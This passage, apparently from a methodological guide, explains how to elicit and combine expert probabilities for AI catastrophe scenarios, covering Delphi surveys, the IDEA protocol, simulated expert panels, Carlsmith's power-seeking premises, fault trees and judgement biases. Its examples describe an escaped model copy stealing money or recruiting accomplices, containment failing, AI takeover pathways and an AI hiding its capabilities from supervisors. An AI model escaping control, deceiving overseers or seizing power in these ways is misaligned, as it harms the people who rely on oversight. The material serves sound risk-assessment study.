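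Kilian and colleagues later looked for the missing connections by calculating correlations between the ratings. Fast transition, for example, had a strong negative correlation with arrival after more than 40 years. Such a correlation shows how the ratings vary together, not whether one event would make the other more likely. After removing contradictory pairs of conditions, the researchers gave each remaining pair a joint score by averaging its two likelihood scores. Human-level AI had a likelihood of 0.51 and a competitive transition had 0.55, so the pair got 0.53. If these scores were probabilities, they would break the conjunction rule, because the pair scores higher than human-level AI alone. The four scenarios the researchers built from such pairs therefore have likelihood scores, but nobody has estimated the probability of any of them.

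A smaller survey could preserve much of this information. The organiser can have experts rate each element on its own and, after each rating, ask, "Which other element on this list would change your answer most, and in which direction?" For fifteen elements, each expert would give fifteen short additional answers, which would have shown how the two experts in the example differed.

### Spreading 100 points over levels of harm

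In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) report a three-round Delphi survey of 272 experts from 37 countries, conducted between September and November 2025. In the second and third rounds, experts saw how the others had answered, read their anonymous comments, and could then change their own ratings. The study covered 24 risk domains, such as fraud, environmental harm and AI systems with dangerous capabilities. These domains are much broader than the elements of a scenario, but the same method would work for elements too.

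For each domain, each expert distributed 100 points over five levels of harm during the next five years, from "negligible" to "catastrophic". An expert who put 40 points on "substantial" was giving that level a probability of 40%. This format covers both likelihood and harm in one question but keeps them separate. Experts answered twice, once assuming that organisations and governments continue as they are, and once assuming that they make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

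Asking experts for a whole distribution of harm showed a difference that asking only for the most likely level would have missed. Dangerous capabilities and competition between developers had the same average severity, 3.49 on a scale from 1 to 5, but experts gave dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance of catastrophic harm and competition 16.6%. The uncertainty ranges around these two percentages overlap.

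Experts rated only the domains where they said they had expertise, so 34 people rated environmental harm and 163 rated the lack of transparency in AI systems. This spares people from guessing about subjects they do not know, but it means that different people judge different domains, and specialists may be unusually worried about their own field. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this, and they also asked all the experts to choose their three greatest concerns from the full list. The resulting order differed from the ranking by severity. Excessive reliance on AI, for example, came eighth among the concerns but twentieth by severity. For a scenario, it seems better to let everyone answer and record what each person knows about, because a security engineer and a lawyer may both have something to say about the manager's silence.

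### What "catastrophic" does to the result

Experts in the study gave 18 of the 24 domains at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm within five years if nothing changes. Assuming pragmatic efforts to reduce the risks, they still put five domains above 10% and all 24 at 5% or more.

An outcome could reach the top level of the scale in ten ways, including more than a million deaths, a financial loss above $100 billion, the collapse of democracy worldwide and a global loss of privacy. A top rating therefore doesn't necessarily mean millions of deaths. Saeri and colleagues admit that these outcomes are not equally bad, and suggest that a permanent authoritarian regime might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. Equating $100 billion with a million deaths values a life at $100,000, which most people would find far too low.

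The financial threshold matters a lot for domains that hardly anyone expects to kill a million people. One expert on discrimination wrote that the cost of biased AI would be very hard to keep under $20 billion a year. That is $100 billion over five years, so ordinary losses in hiring, insurance and lending could reach the catastrophic level without any single disaster. The survey did not record which of the ten kinds of harm an expert had in mind, so readers can't tell how much of a domain's percentage came from deaths and how much from financial losses.

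The researchers had already raised this threshold from $10 billion to $100 billion after a pilot test in which six experts thought aloud while filling in the form. The original limit was too low because some of the risks already cause more damage than that every year. But the level below still ended at $10 billion, so an expert who expected a loss of $50 billion had no correct level to choose.

Such percentages can depend heavily on the definition of catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues mention forecasting tournaments that set the threshold at about 800 million deaths and produced estimates for 2030 of 0.01 to 0.35%. The participants also differed, so the definition does not explain the whole gap. But readers can't tell what "a 10% chance of catastrophe" means without knowing the threshold.

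The 10% figure is also an average over experts who disagreed most about this level. If nine experts say 2% and one says 82%, the average is 10%, though none of them believes it. For false information, the fifth most severe domain, the average was 12.8% with an uncertainty range of 8.9% to 18.1%, so it may not belong above the 10% line. Saeri and colleagues call 10% a descriptive reference level and warn that small changes in the scale could move domains across it. They nevertheless argue, citing American dam safety guidelines, that many risk frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. That comparison works only if the guidelines cover the same kind of catastrophe, which the financial threshold makes doubtful for some domains.

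The survey is still good evidence that a large group of specialists considers very serious harm within five years a real possibility in many areas. Anyone using the method for a scenario should either ask about one kind of harm or have experts write down the kind they had in mind, which takes a few seconds per answer.

A scale can also lack a category that fits an element. One of the 24 domains was the welfare of AI systems, but none of the ten kinds of harm included harm to an AI. Experts were told to adapt the column on human and civil rights, and several found this hard. Saeri and colleagues left the results out of their charts and warned readers not to take the low ratings as a judgement that the issue is unimportant. In a less careful study, such low ratings could have led people to drop the element from later discussions.

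### The IDEA protocol

Both surveys collected a little from many people. The IDEA protocol collects much more from a few. Its name stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate", and researchers had used it in environmental risk assessment and political science before Murray and colleagues applied it to AI-assisted cyberattacks in 2025. It has four steps:

1. Each expert studies the question and the background material and makes an estimate alone.
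2. The experts discuss their first estimates together.
3. Each expert makes a second estimate and may change the first one or leave it as it was.
4. The organiser combines the second estimates.

The first step ensures that every expert has an opinion before hearing anyone else's. The discussion then brings out misunderstandings, such as the one between the two experts who both gave 10% for different reasons. Unlike a consensus meeting, the protocol doesn't require the experts to agree on a number.

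To reduce overconfidence, experts give each estimate in four parts: a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies between those two. For the manager's silence, one expert might answer 30%, 10%, 60%, and "80% sure". Another, who has read dozens of accident inquiries, might answer 30%, 25%, 40%, and "80% sure". The second expert's narrower range shows that she thinks she knows more. She may be wrong, so the discussion should cover her reasons as well as her numbers.

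Murray and colleagues add help for experts who are not used to probabilities. The experts receive precisely worded questions, forecasting advice, past cases and, where available, figures for how often similar events have happened. They can also do short exercises to check how well their confidence matches their accuracy. People with a strong forecasting record join the discussion to question the experts' reasoning.

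Each question links an element to something measurable about AI. Typically, experts are asked to suppose that a certain programming task is the hardest an AI model can reliably solve, and to estimate how likely it is that a criminal group with full access to the model could develop a particular type of malware. They do this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty, so their answers show how the estimated probability changes as AI improves and can still be used when a better model comes out. The weak point is the link between the tasks and real attacks. Jackson and colleagues note that tests of AI models are better at showing whether an ability exists than at showing how much difference it makes in practice.

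To combine the estimates, Murray and colleagues turn each expert's four answers into a range of values with different weights. A computer then draws many complete sets of values, each from a single expert, with every expert counting equally. This keeps together the answers of someone who thinks attackers are skilled at everything, rather than mixing one expert's view of the first step with another's view of the second.

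To test whether their reviewers were paying attention, they also sent a cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities to review, after falsifying three of them and the reasons given for them. He argued that all three were wrong. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one person. A larger test would also have to measure how often experts reject unaltered estimates, since a reviewer who objected to everything would catch every fake. Still, any organiser can easily copy the idea by planting one absurd estimate in the material and seeing who notices.

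The main drawback is that it can take experts up to a month of part-time work, because a single model can contain dozens of elements, each with five levels of difficulty and two rounds of estimates. For most scenario exercises, it would make more sense to have everyone rate all the elements on a simple scale first. The organiser can then use IDEA for the three or four elements shared by many routes to the same failure.

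### Panels simulated by language models

Few people know enough about both AI and a field such as biological weapons production to serve on such a panel, and they are busy. Murray and colleagues therefore tried having a language model play the experts. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write profiles of cybersecurity specialists with different backgrounds, including one who led simulated attacks on large companies. They then had a model answer the questions as each of five such specialists, analysing the programming task before giving an estimate with reasons. They averaged the five answers.

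The researchers checked the method in several ways. The simulated experts distinguished hard tasks from easy ones and gave higher risk estimates for more capable AI. Their answers also changed sensibly when the attacker became stronger or the defences improved. Estimates based on two different tests of similar AI abilities stayed within 3.6 percentage points of each other. These results show that the answers are consistent, which is necessary for accuracy but does not guarantee it. The simulated panel's trends and reasoning closely matched those of one of two groups of human experts, but the two groups differed, so the match does not establish who was right.

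In *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, Ross and Ross (2026) go further by having a single model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, play five experts who discuss each question. Their subject is Germany's energy supply, not AI risk. They instruct the experts to be critical and not to converge too quickly, but also to agree on one answer for every item. The discussions come to more than 250,000 words, and anyone can trace a decision back through them, which is rarely possible with a human workshop. But both the disagreement and the consensus come from the instructions, and the five experts are likely to miss the same things because they share one model's training. Ross and Ross mention using a different model for each expert, which would at least show how much the answers depend on the choice of model.

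Murray co-wrote the workshop report, so it is not an entirely independent assessment of his method. Some participants worried that simulated experts are new and lack empirical support, but there was also a strong wish to find out whether they could replace or supplement human experts. The argument for simulated experts rests mostly on the shortage of human experts and the cost of consulting them. Skilled human forecasters are another possible substitute, but participants were unsure whether their general ability would carry over to very technical questions.

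Jackson and colleagues cite studies in which simulated experts' estimates correlated well with people's. But estimates can correlate perfectly and still differ greatly, as they would if the simulated experts always gave half the human figure. Jackson and colleagues also describe research in which language models favoured subjects that are common in their training data, and different models gave inconsistent answers. Officials may be less willing to act on a simulated judgement than on an equally good human one. The report recommends combining simulated and human judgements under human oversight, using the same structured procedure that people would follow.

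The safest way to use a simulated panel in a scenario exercise is to test the draft questionnaire on it before the human experts arrive. The panel can go through the questions in minutes, and its written reasons may reveal that a question has two meanings. Any ratings it gives belong in a separate column, because five simulated answers combined with eight human ones would make up more than a third of the average.

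Jackson and colleagues raise another doubt that applies especially to catastrophe scenarios. The tools that make the estimates are the same kind of system as the ones being assessed, and as they become more capable, their answers could become biased in ways that serve ends other than accuracy. This hardly matters when estimating whether a manager would keep quiet, but it matters a great deal for an element such as "the AI system conceals what it can do from its supervisors", so people should rate elements of that kind themselves.

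## Estimating the probability of a chain of steps

Even careful ratings of single elements do not give the probability of a scenario, because the elements affect one another. To estimate it, an organiser has to put the elements in order and ask how probable each one is if all the earlier ones have happened. Multiplying the answers gives the probability of the whole chain:

P(A₁ and A₂ and … and Aₙ) = P(A₁) × P(A₂ | A₁) × … × P(Aₙ | A₁ and … and Aₙ₋₁)

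The vertical bar means "given". The formula holds for any order of the steps, but chronological order usually suits experts best because it lets them reason from causes to effects.

The usual mistake is to multiply ratings that experts gave without assuming the earlier steps. Suppose that an AI company is equally likely to be careless or careful, and that outsiders can't tell which. Within each type of company, the three elements below don't affect one another:

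| Element | Careless company | Careful company | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of the weights gets out | 20% | 2% | 11% |
| The manager keeps quiet about a warning | 80% | 10% | 45% |
| Nobody else notices for a year | 80% | 10% | 45% |

An expert who rates each element separately would multiply the averages and get 11% × 45% × 45% = 2.2%. But the chain has a probability of 12.8% in a careless company and 0.02% in a careful one, so the correct figure is the average of the two, about 6.4%, which is nearly three times as high. Rating the elements separately ignores the fact that a leak is evidence of a careless company. After learning of a leak, the expert should raise the probability of the manager's silence from 45% to about 74%.

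Multiplying the separate probabilities of each step can also give too high an estimate. Suppose a serious public accident with AI has a 50% chance of happening, and governments have a 60% chance of passing no new rules. Multiplying these gives a 30% chance of both. But if an accident would cut the chance of inaction to 30%, the chance of both is 15%.

The wording of a question can help experts reason as if the earlier steps had happened. If asked "How likely is the manager's silence, given the leak?", they can easily give the number they already had in mind. It is better to tell them that an inquiry has confirmed the leak and ask what they infer about the company from this before asking for a probability.

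### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known estimate of this kind for an AI catastrophe is in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) by Joseph Carlsmith, who was then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith divided one argument for concern into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true. The argument concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or strategy, and that plan with a good understanding of how power would help them. An existential catastrophe is, roughly, an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity.

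His premises and probabilities were:

1. By 2070, it becomes possible and affordable to build such systems (65%).
2. There are strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to use (40%).
4. Some systems in use seek power in ways that together cause more than $1 trillion of damage (65%).
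5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe (95%).

The product is 5.1%, which he rounded to about 5%. His explanations show how assuming the earlier premises affects his estimates. In giving the trillion-dollar damage a 65% chance, he reasoned that if unsafe systems are both tempting and much easier to build, somebody will probably use them, which raises the figure a lot. But he also expected smaller accidents to come first, so the premise requires that people fail to respond to them adequately.

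Carlsmith warned readers not to put much weight on the numbers. His low and high estimates for the premises gave overall probabilities of about 1% and about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. He did not publish new figures for the six premises, so readers can't tell which ones he had changed his mind about.

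### Where the reviewers disagreed

Open Philanthropy invited reviews of the report and published twelve, with the reviewers' probabilities. Their overall estimates ranged from 0.00002% to more than 77%, and half were 2% or lower. The forecasting company Good Judgment later asked 21 "superforecasters", people with outstanding forecasting records, to estimate the probabilities of the same premises. The table compares Carlsmith's estimates with those of the superforecasters and two of the reviewers, the philosopher David Thorstad and Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led *AI 2027*. The superforecasters' figures are medians from May 2023.

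| Premise | Carlsmith | Kokotajlo | Thorstad | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Possible and affordable by 2070 | 65% | 77% | 75% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 90% | 20% | 90% |
| 3. Safe systems much harder to build | 40% | 75% | 0.1% | 58% |
| 4. More than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 90% | 30% | 25% |
| 5. Humanity loses power | 40% | 95% | 0.5% | 5% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 98% | 98% | 40% |
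| Product of the six | 5% | 44% | 0.00002% | 0.2% |
| Overall estimate | 5% | 65% | 0.00002% | 1% |

The product of Kokotajlo's probabilities is about two million times Thorstad's, but they almost agree about when such systems will be possible. Most of the gap comes from their disagreement about whether safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones and whether the damage would grow until humanity lost power. If they were revising a scenario together, they would gain little from arguing about its dates.

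Although the superforecasters' overall figure was only 1%, they gave higher probabilities than Carlsmith did to the first three premises and much lower ones to the rest. They expected systems that are hard to make safe, but doubted that these would do enormous damage or take over. Their 40% for the last premise is a different kind of disagreement, since whether a permanent loss of power would be a catastrophe is largely a question of values. An organiser would do better to end the chain at the last event and ask separately how bad that event would be.

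Some disagreement probably came from the wording. One anonymous reviewer gave the last premise a probability far below 0.1%, while the nine others who estimated it all gave 50% or more. That reviewer probably understood the premise differently.

The last two rows of the table also show a problem with multiplying medians. The superforecasters' medians multiply to 0.2%, but their median overall estimate was 1%. The median for each premise can come from a different person, so the product may match nobody's view. Suppose three experts rate two steps, the first giving 100% and 10%, the second 10% and 100%, and the third 10% and 10%. Both medians are 10%, which multiply to 1%, but two of the three experts give the whole chain a 10% chance. Multiplying each expert's own figures first and then taking the median is safer.

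### The multiple-stage objection

Kokotajlo's own probabilities for the premises multiply to 44%, but he put the overall risk at 65%. One worry in his review was a bias that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, calls the "multiple-stage fallacy". On this view, a person can make almost any claim look improbable by splitting it into enough steps.

*Multiple stage fallacy*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, illustrates the fallacy with a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015, Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination for president, reasoning that Trump would have to pass six stages with at best a 50% chance at each. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance that he would pass the other two, but prediction markets gave him 75%. According to the entry, a low figure may have been reasonable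 in 2015, and the likelier error was to think that Trump would still have only even chances at each of the last two stages after winning the first four, because those wins would show that he was a much stronger candidate than Silver had assumed.

This is only one forecast, and traders in March knew not only that Trump had passed four stages but also how much he had won by and who his remaining rivals were. Still, the example shows how hard it is to imagine being surprised four times and revise one's beliefs as much as real surprises would require.

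People also avoid probabilities close to 100%, partly because they have read that experts are overconfident. The effect on a long chain is large:

| Probability of each step | Three steps | Six steps |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% | 1.6% |
| 80% | 51% | 26% |
| 95% | 86% | 74% |

An expert who is uncomfortable giving any step more than 80% cannot give a six-step chain more than about 26%, whatever the evidence. A sceptic who wants a low answer can get one by adding steps. The listed steps also may not all be necessary, because there may be other ways to reach the same outcome.

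In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021), Nate Soares of MIRI applied the objection to the six premises. He noted that "reasonable uncertainty" about each step pushes a six-step estimate towards 1.5% and a three-step one towards 12.5%, and that 5% falls between them. He also gave the premises of a three-step version of the argument probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. He guessed that the product for all six premises would be lower, and it was 69%. This was one person choosing numbers quickly, and he expected the result, so the exercise illustrates the bias but doesn't measure it.

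Carlsmith anticipated part of this. His report includes the three-premise version, which also gives about 5%, and versions that estimate the chance of avoiding catastrophe at about 95%. But he deliberately made his answers consistent, so their agreement is not an independent check. Soares adds that the versions about avoiding catastrophe can't reveal the bias, because in them humanity survives if any one of several things goes right. Middling probabilities for six such things push the chance of survival towards 98%.

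He suggests instead a chain in which survival needs several things to go right. Humanity might need at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem, and a research community that handles it competently. If these have probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which are illustrative and not his own estimates, the chance of survival is only 22.5%. The example shows that someone who seems cautious can arrive at a 5% or a 77.5% chance of catastrophe, depending on whether they treat catastrophe or survival as the outcome that requires every step.

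### Replies to the objection

Carlsmith replied in comments on the review that the alternative chain also depends on a strong claim, that humanity needs all three things. Humanity might survive with less time, or a mediocre research community might solve an easy problem. Some outcomes do require many separate events, such as winning the lottery and then being struck by lightning during a shark attack. The task is to divide an argument where it naturally divides, without adding steps for effect. If one underlying cause makes several steps likely, he would make that cause a separate step. Silver, for instance, could have first asked whether Trump was a very effective campaigner.

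They also disagreed about how closely the steps are related. Soares expects that if the first few surprising steps come true, whatever caused them will probably cause the later ones too. Carlsmith accepts this in principle and suggests rapid AI progress and general incompetence in society as possible common causes. But he sees no strong link in the world between how soon advanced AI arrives and how hard it is to make safe. The two may still be linked in an expert's beliefs. If a theory she rejected turns out to be right about two steps, she has more reason to trust what it predicts about the next. Her conditional probabilities should reflect this even when the earlier steps don't cause the later one.

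Yudkowsky advises against the method altogether. The programmer Jeff Kaufman disagrees. He had estimated the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later) would work, and Yudkowsky had called his estimate "absolutely ridiculous and egregious". In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), Kaufman points out that his probabilities did assume that the earlier steps had happened, and that he saw only one serious route to revival. He had also wanted cryonics to work, and had decided beforehand what probability would persuade him to sign up. He admits that his first version had a related fault: it included so many "other" reasons for failure that they added up to a 75% chance of failing.

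Kaufman also observes that businesses regularly estimate what share of people will complete a series of steps by estimating each step, and that this works much better than guessing the total. This is a good argument for multiplying the conditional probabilities of the steps. But businesses can count how many people complete each step, and nobody has such counts for the steps to an AI catastrophe, so the method's success in business is little evidence of how well experts can guess those probabilities.

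The objection therefore gives good reasons to distrust the numbers people supply, but not to reject the formula. Carlsmith notes that finding a bias in one method doesn't show that another is better. A direct guess at the total probability can also hide how many things have to happen. It is sensible to collect both estimates. The superforecasters' questionnaire asked whether the product of their probabilities differed from the answer they would have given directly, and in which direction. If an expert's product is 3% and her direct answer is 20%, she should look for a step she rated too low or a route the chain leaves out.

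A larger panel could also measure how splitting an argument into more steps affects the estimates. The organiser would randomly give half of the experts the argument in three steps and the other half the same argument in six steps. If the products of the step probabilities were much lower in the second group, the number of steps would be a likely reason.

### What a second route adds

Carlsmith calls his 5% a lower bound, because other routes can lead to the same outcome. For example, someone might build dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity, without strong incentives. Carlsmith would add perhaps one or two percentage points for all such cases.

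The size of the addition depends on how much probability the chain leaves behind at each step. By his figures, there is a 31% chance that the first two premises are true but the third is false:

65% × 80% × 60% = 31.2%

In this case, safe systems are not much harder to build, but people might still lose control through carelessness. If, as an illustration, this has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe, it adds 3.1 percentage points and raises the total from 5.1% to 8.3%, an increase of about 60%. The probabilities of the two routes can be added because the premise is true in one and false in the other, so they cannot both happen.

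When two routes can both happen, adding them counts the overlap twice. If they are independent, the easiest method is to calculate the chance that both fail and subtract it from 100%. Two independent routes with probabilities of 10% and 30% give

1 − (0.9 × 0.7) = 37%

Most people would find it hard to keep track of more than a few such routes in a list. Engineers draw a diagram.

### Fault trees

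A fault tree starts from the outcome and works backwards to the events that could cause it. An AND gate means that all the events below it must happen, while an OR gate means that any one of them is enough. Jackson and colleagues trace the first large-scale use of the method to a 1975 study of nuclear reactor safety. That study also used event trees, which start from an initial failure and branch forward according to whether each safeguard works.

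Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew such a tree for AI. They considered one kind of catastrophe, in which people build an AI that can improve itself, it becomes far more intelligent than they are, and it gains enough power to do as it likes. Six conditions sit under AND gates:

- Superintelligence through self-improvement is possible.
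- Somebody builds an AI that can start the process.
- Attempts to contain it fail.
- Attempts to give it safe goals fail.
- It does not make its own goals safe.
- Nothing deters it from acting on them.

The tree lists alternative ways to meet some of these conditions. For example, people could build the first AI from a new design or by copying a whole human brain into a computer. Copying a brain would involve scanning it, translating the scan into a digital model and running the model, so this route contains its own chain of steps. The tree also has boxes marked "other" for unlisted routes, which is useful because people tend to overlook what is missing from a fault tree.

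Barrett and Baum gave no probabilities because they considered many of the values too uncertain without much more research. The structure of the fault tree can matter more than the numbers. They list four kinds of safety measure that developers might build into an AI before it starts improving itself, one of them a catch-all. They don't know whether one working measure would be enough or all four would have to work, so they mark the gate "AND/OR?". Suppose each measure has an independent 20% chance of failing. If one is enough, safety fails only when all four fail, a probability of 0.16%. If all four are necessary, safety fails when any of them fails, a probability of 59%. A panel could learn more by settling which gate is right than by spending a day refining the 20% estimate.

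Even specialists can confuse "and" gates with "or" gates. Barrett and Baum write that containment fails if the limits on self-improvement fail "or" if containment of the resulting superintelligence fails, but their next sentence restates this with "and". If each failure has a 50% chance and the two are independent, the probability that containment fails is 75% with "or" and 25% with "and". They define containment as including any measure that keeps the AI from gaining decisive power, so one success should be enough and "and" seems right. An organiser can catch such slips by reading every gate aloud as a sentence and checking whether it is true.

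Multiplying probabilities in a fault tree is also only valid if the events are independent, so the problem of the careless company arises again. One solution is to calculate the tree twice, for a careless company and for a careful one, and average the results. Jackson and colleagues describe a more general tool, the Bayesian network, which records how the probability of each event depends on others. However, it requires many more judgements. An element with five yes-or-no causes needs 32 conditional probabilities, one for each combination of causes.

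They also warn that methods from nuclear engineering assume people can identify in advance how a system may fail. This is much harder for AI systems that do many different tasks in open-ended environments. The total at the top of a tree covers only the failures that the people who built it thought of.

### What a tree shows about an unlikely element

When an expert doubts an element, the tree shows whether the outcome depends on it. Suppose that the escaped copy in the 2029 story has a 10% chance of getting out, and that there is then a 60% chance that no warning reaches the government in time. The copy also needs money for servers, which it could earn from freelance work (10%), steal (30%) or get from a human accomplice (20%). If these three sources are independent, the chance that at least one works is about 50%. The whole failure has a probability of

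10% × 60% × 50% = 3%

If an expert thinks freelance work is impossible, the estimate falls only to 2.6%, because the copy can still steal the money or find an accomplice. Putting the chance of escape at 1% lowers the estimate to 0.3%, because every route in the tree begins with the escape. The story mentions only freelance work, so an estimate based on the story alone would be 0.6%, a fifth of the full figure.

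In a larger tree, it helps to list the combinations of events that are just enough to cause the outcome, which engineers call minimal cut sets. An element is necessary if it appears in all of them. If it appears in only a few, the outcome can happen without it, though the other routes may be too improbable to matter much.

Barrett and Baum include one route that they expect some readers to doubt, in which an AI slowly becomes superintelligent by acquiring more and more hardware. They acknowledge that an AI that could get more hardware than its designers intended might well get most of the world's hardware at once. Keeping the slow route adds only one box to the diagram, and they point out that anyone who later puts numbers into the tree can give it a low probability.

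Whether an element is necessary also depends on which outcome is being estimated. Self-improving AI is essential to Barrett and Baum's tree because they chose to study that kind of catastrophe, but it is not one of Carlsmith's six premises. An expert who thinks such self-improvement will never happen has a strong objection to the tree, but has not yet given a reason to rule out humanity losing power to AI in some other way.

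## Recognising judgements that come from the story or the group

A probability that depends on how someone told the story is unreliable even if the arithmetic is correct. An expert may rate the same element differently when it comes with a motive, when the form lists other possibilities beside it, when she answers in odds instead of percentages, or when colleagues are listening. Psychologists have measured several of these effects, mostly with questions about medicine, politics and crime. Hardly anyone has measured them in AI experts, so nobody knows how large they are in a panel on AI scenarios.

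### Details that make an event seem likelier

In experiments published in 1983, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman tested whether adding a cause to an event makes people think it more probable. Their subjects included 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would suspend relations. By the conjunction rule, the second probability cannot be higher than the first. Yet the average estimate was 0.47% for both events and 0.14% for the suspension alone.

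An invasion would be a good reason to break off relations. People naturally consider how likely a break would be after an invasion, and that probability is fairly high. Tversky and Kahneman think this probability raises people's estimate of both events happening, even though the invasion itself is improbable.

They also checked whether people had simply misread such questions. They asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were both over 55 and had had one. The second figure cannot be higher than the first, but 65% of the students made it higher. Those students' average estimate for the second figure was 45%. Another group, asked what percentage of the men over 55 had had a heart attack, said 59%. The estimates differ, so the first students had not just answered that easier question instead.

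A motive can have the same effect as a cause. Students read about John P., a secretive businessman with a conviction for smuggling, and ranked possible findings of a police investigation. 23% thought he was more likely to have killed an employee than to be a drug addict. This rose to 50% when the finding included a motive, that he killed the employee to stop him from talking to the police. Tversky and Kahneman found that a motive tends to raise the estimate when it explains the act, is fairly likely itself and would not have occurred to the reader. The product launch in the 2029 story fits this description well.

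The launch may therefore make the manager's silence seem more likely than it is, or it may correct an estimate that was too low. The two averages from Istanbul are inconsistent, but this does not show which group was wrong. The forecasters who read only about diplomatic relations may not have thought of an invasion, and might have given a higher figure if they had. This explanation fits another result, in which adding a dramatic price rise to a 30% fall in American oil consumption raised the average estimate only from 0.22% to 0.36%. Tversky and Kahneman suspect the effect was smaller because anyone who imagines such a fall already thinks of higher prices.

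The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argues that many of these errors can be "made to disappear" by asking about frequencies instead of probabilities. Collins, in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, reviews the dispute and sympathises with Gigerenzer's approach, but much less with his wish to discredit the original findings. Tversky and Kahneman's own results partly support Gigerenzer. They put the question about heart attacks to different groups of students in four ways:

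| How the students answered | Share who made the error |
|---|---|
| In percentages | 65% |
| In percentages, after estimating the percentage of men over 55 | 31% |
| As a number of men out of 100 | 25% |
| As a number out of 100, after estimating the number over 55 | 11% |

An organiser can copy the last version by asking experts to imagine 100 companies that detect a leak of their model's weights. The experts then estimate in how many the first manager to hear of it tells nobody for a week, how many have a product launch within days, and in how many both are true. This should make the answers more consistent, but it cannot make them better informed, because the companies are imaginary and nobody can survey them the way they could survey 100 men and count the heart attacks.

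Statistical training is not enough protection. In one of Tversky and Kahneman's problems, trained and untrained people gave similar answers when each person saw only one version, and differed only when the comparison was very obvious. An expert who reads a finished scenario also sees only one version, so the organiser could show her a second version that has the manager's silence but not the launch, and ask her to rate both.

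### Lists that add up to more than 100%

Listing several ways for something to happen, which psychologists call "unpacking", also raises its estimated probability. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, explain this by proposing that people judge descriptions of events, so different descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. A detailed description may remind people of possibilities they had forgotten, or draw their attention to ones they had barely considered.

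Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, tested the theory on doctors. They described a young woman with abdominal pain to 59 physicians at Stanford. Half of them divided 100% among two diagnoses and "none of the above", giving "none of the above" 50% on average. The others received a longer list that named three more diagnoses. They gave these three and "none of the above" a total of 69%, although together these covered the same possibilities as "none of the above" on the shorter list.

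In a second experiment, 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv read about a man of 67 who had just had a heart attack. Each estimated the probability of only one of four outcomes: that he would die in hospital, die later within a year, live for between one and ten years, or live longer than that. The averages were

14% + 26% + 55% + 69% = 164%

Exactly one of the four outcomes had to happen, so the total should have been 100%. The error disappeared when there were only two possibilities. Medical students put the same man's chance of surviving the hospital stay at 78%, and others put his chance of dying during it at 21%, a total of 99%. The doctors therefore gave too much weight to the outcome in front of them when the alternatives were not named, and were not just overrating whatever the question was about.

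In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock found the same problem in exercises much closer to a scenario workshop. After political experts worked through scenarios of possible futures, the probabilities they gave those futures added up to more than 1. Unpacking may also have contributed to the total of 1.51 for the three arrival periods in Kilian and colleagues' survey, although those respondents were ranking conditions more than forecasting.

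This error is easy to make at every OR gate in a fault tree, because the gate names alternative routes. Estimates tend to fall when an event is split into steps that must all happen, as Carlsmith's critics pointed out, and to rise when it is split into alternative routes. An organiser can therefore unintentionally move a panel's answer in either direction by the way they lay out the form.

This is easy to check for when only one of the outcomes can happen. In the 2029 story, a year after the copy escapes, the company might have shut it down, a government might have shut it down, it might have stopped for lack of money, it might still be running, or something else might have happened. If different experts rate these outcomes separately and the average probabilities add up to 160%, unpacking is a likely reason. The check does not work for routes to money that can occur together, such as theft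 and help from an accomplice. For those, the organiser can compare the overall probability calculated from the separate routes with a direct estimate of the probability that the copy gets money at all.

Making every expert divide 100 points among the outcomes prevents an impossible total, but the answers can still depend on which outcomes are listed. The Stanford physicians knew their answers had to add up to 100%, and they still gave gastroenteritis 31% on the short list and 16% on the long one. Redelmeier and colleagues recommend comparing possibilities at a similar level of detail and spelling out the alternatives to the one in question. For the manager's silence, the form should therefore also list some ways the warning could get through, such as the engineer telling someone else, an automatic alert reaching the security team, or a customer noticing.

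Listing possibilities separately can also change decisions. Redelmeier and colleagues told medical students about a patient with a fever and a headache, and asked whether they would order a brain scan. 20% said yes when the description named one possible diagnosis, and 32% when it named five. A planner who reads a long list of ways to lose control of an AI system may also want to spend more on preventing it, even if the list contains nothing new to her.

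### Numbers that people have just seen

Even an irrelevant number on the form can pull estimates towards it. This effect, called anchoring, is especially troublesome for improbable events, because few people have a feel for the difference between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million.

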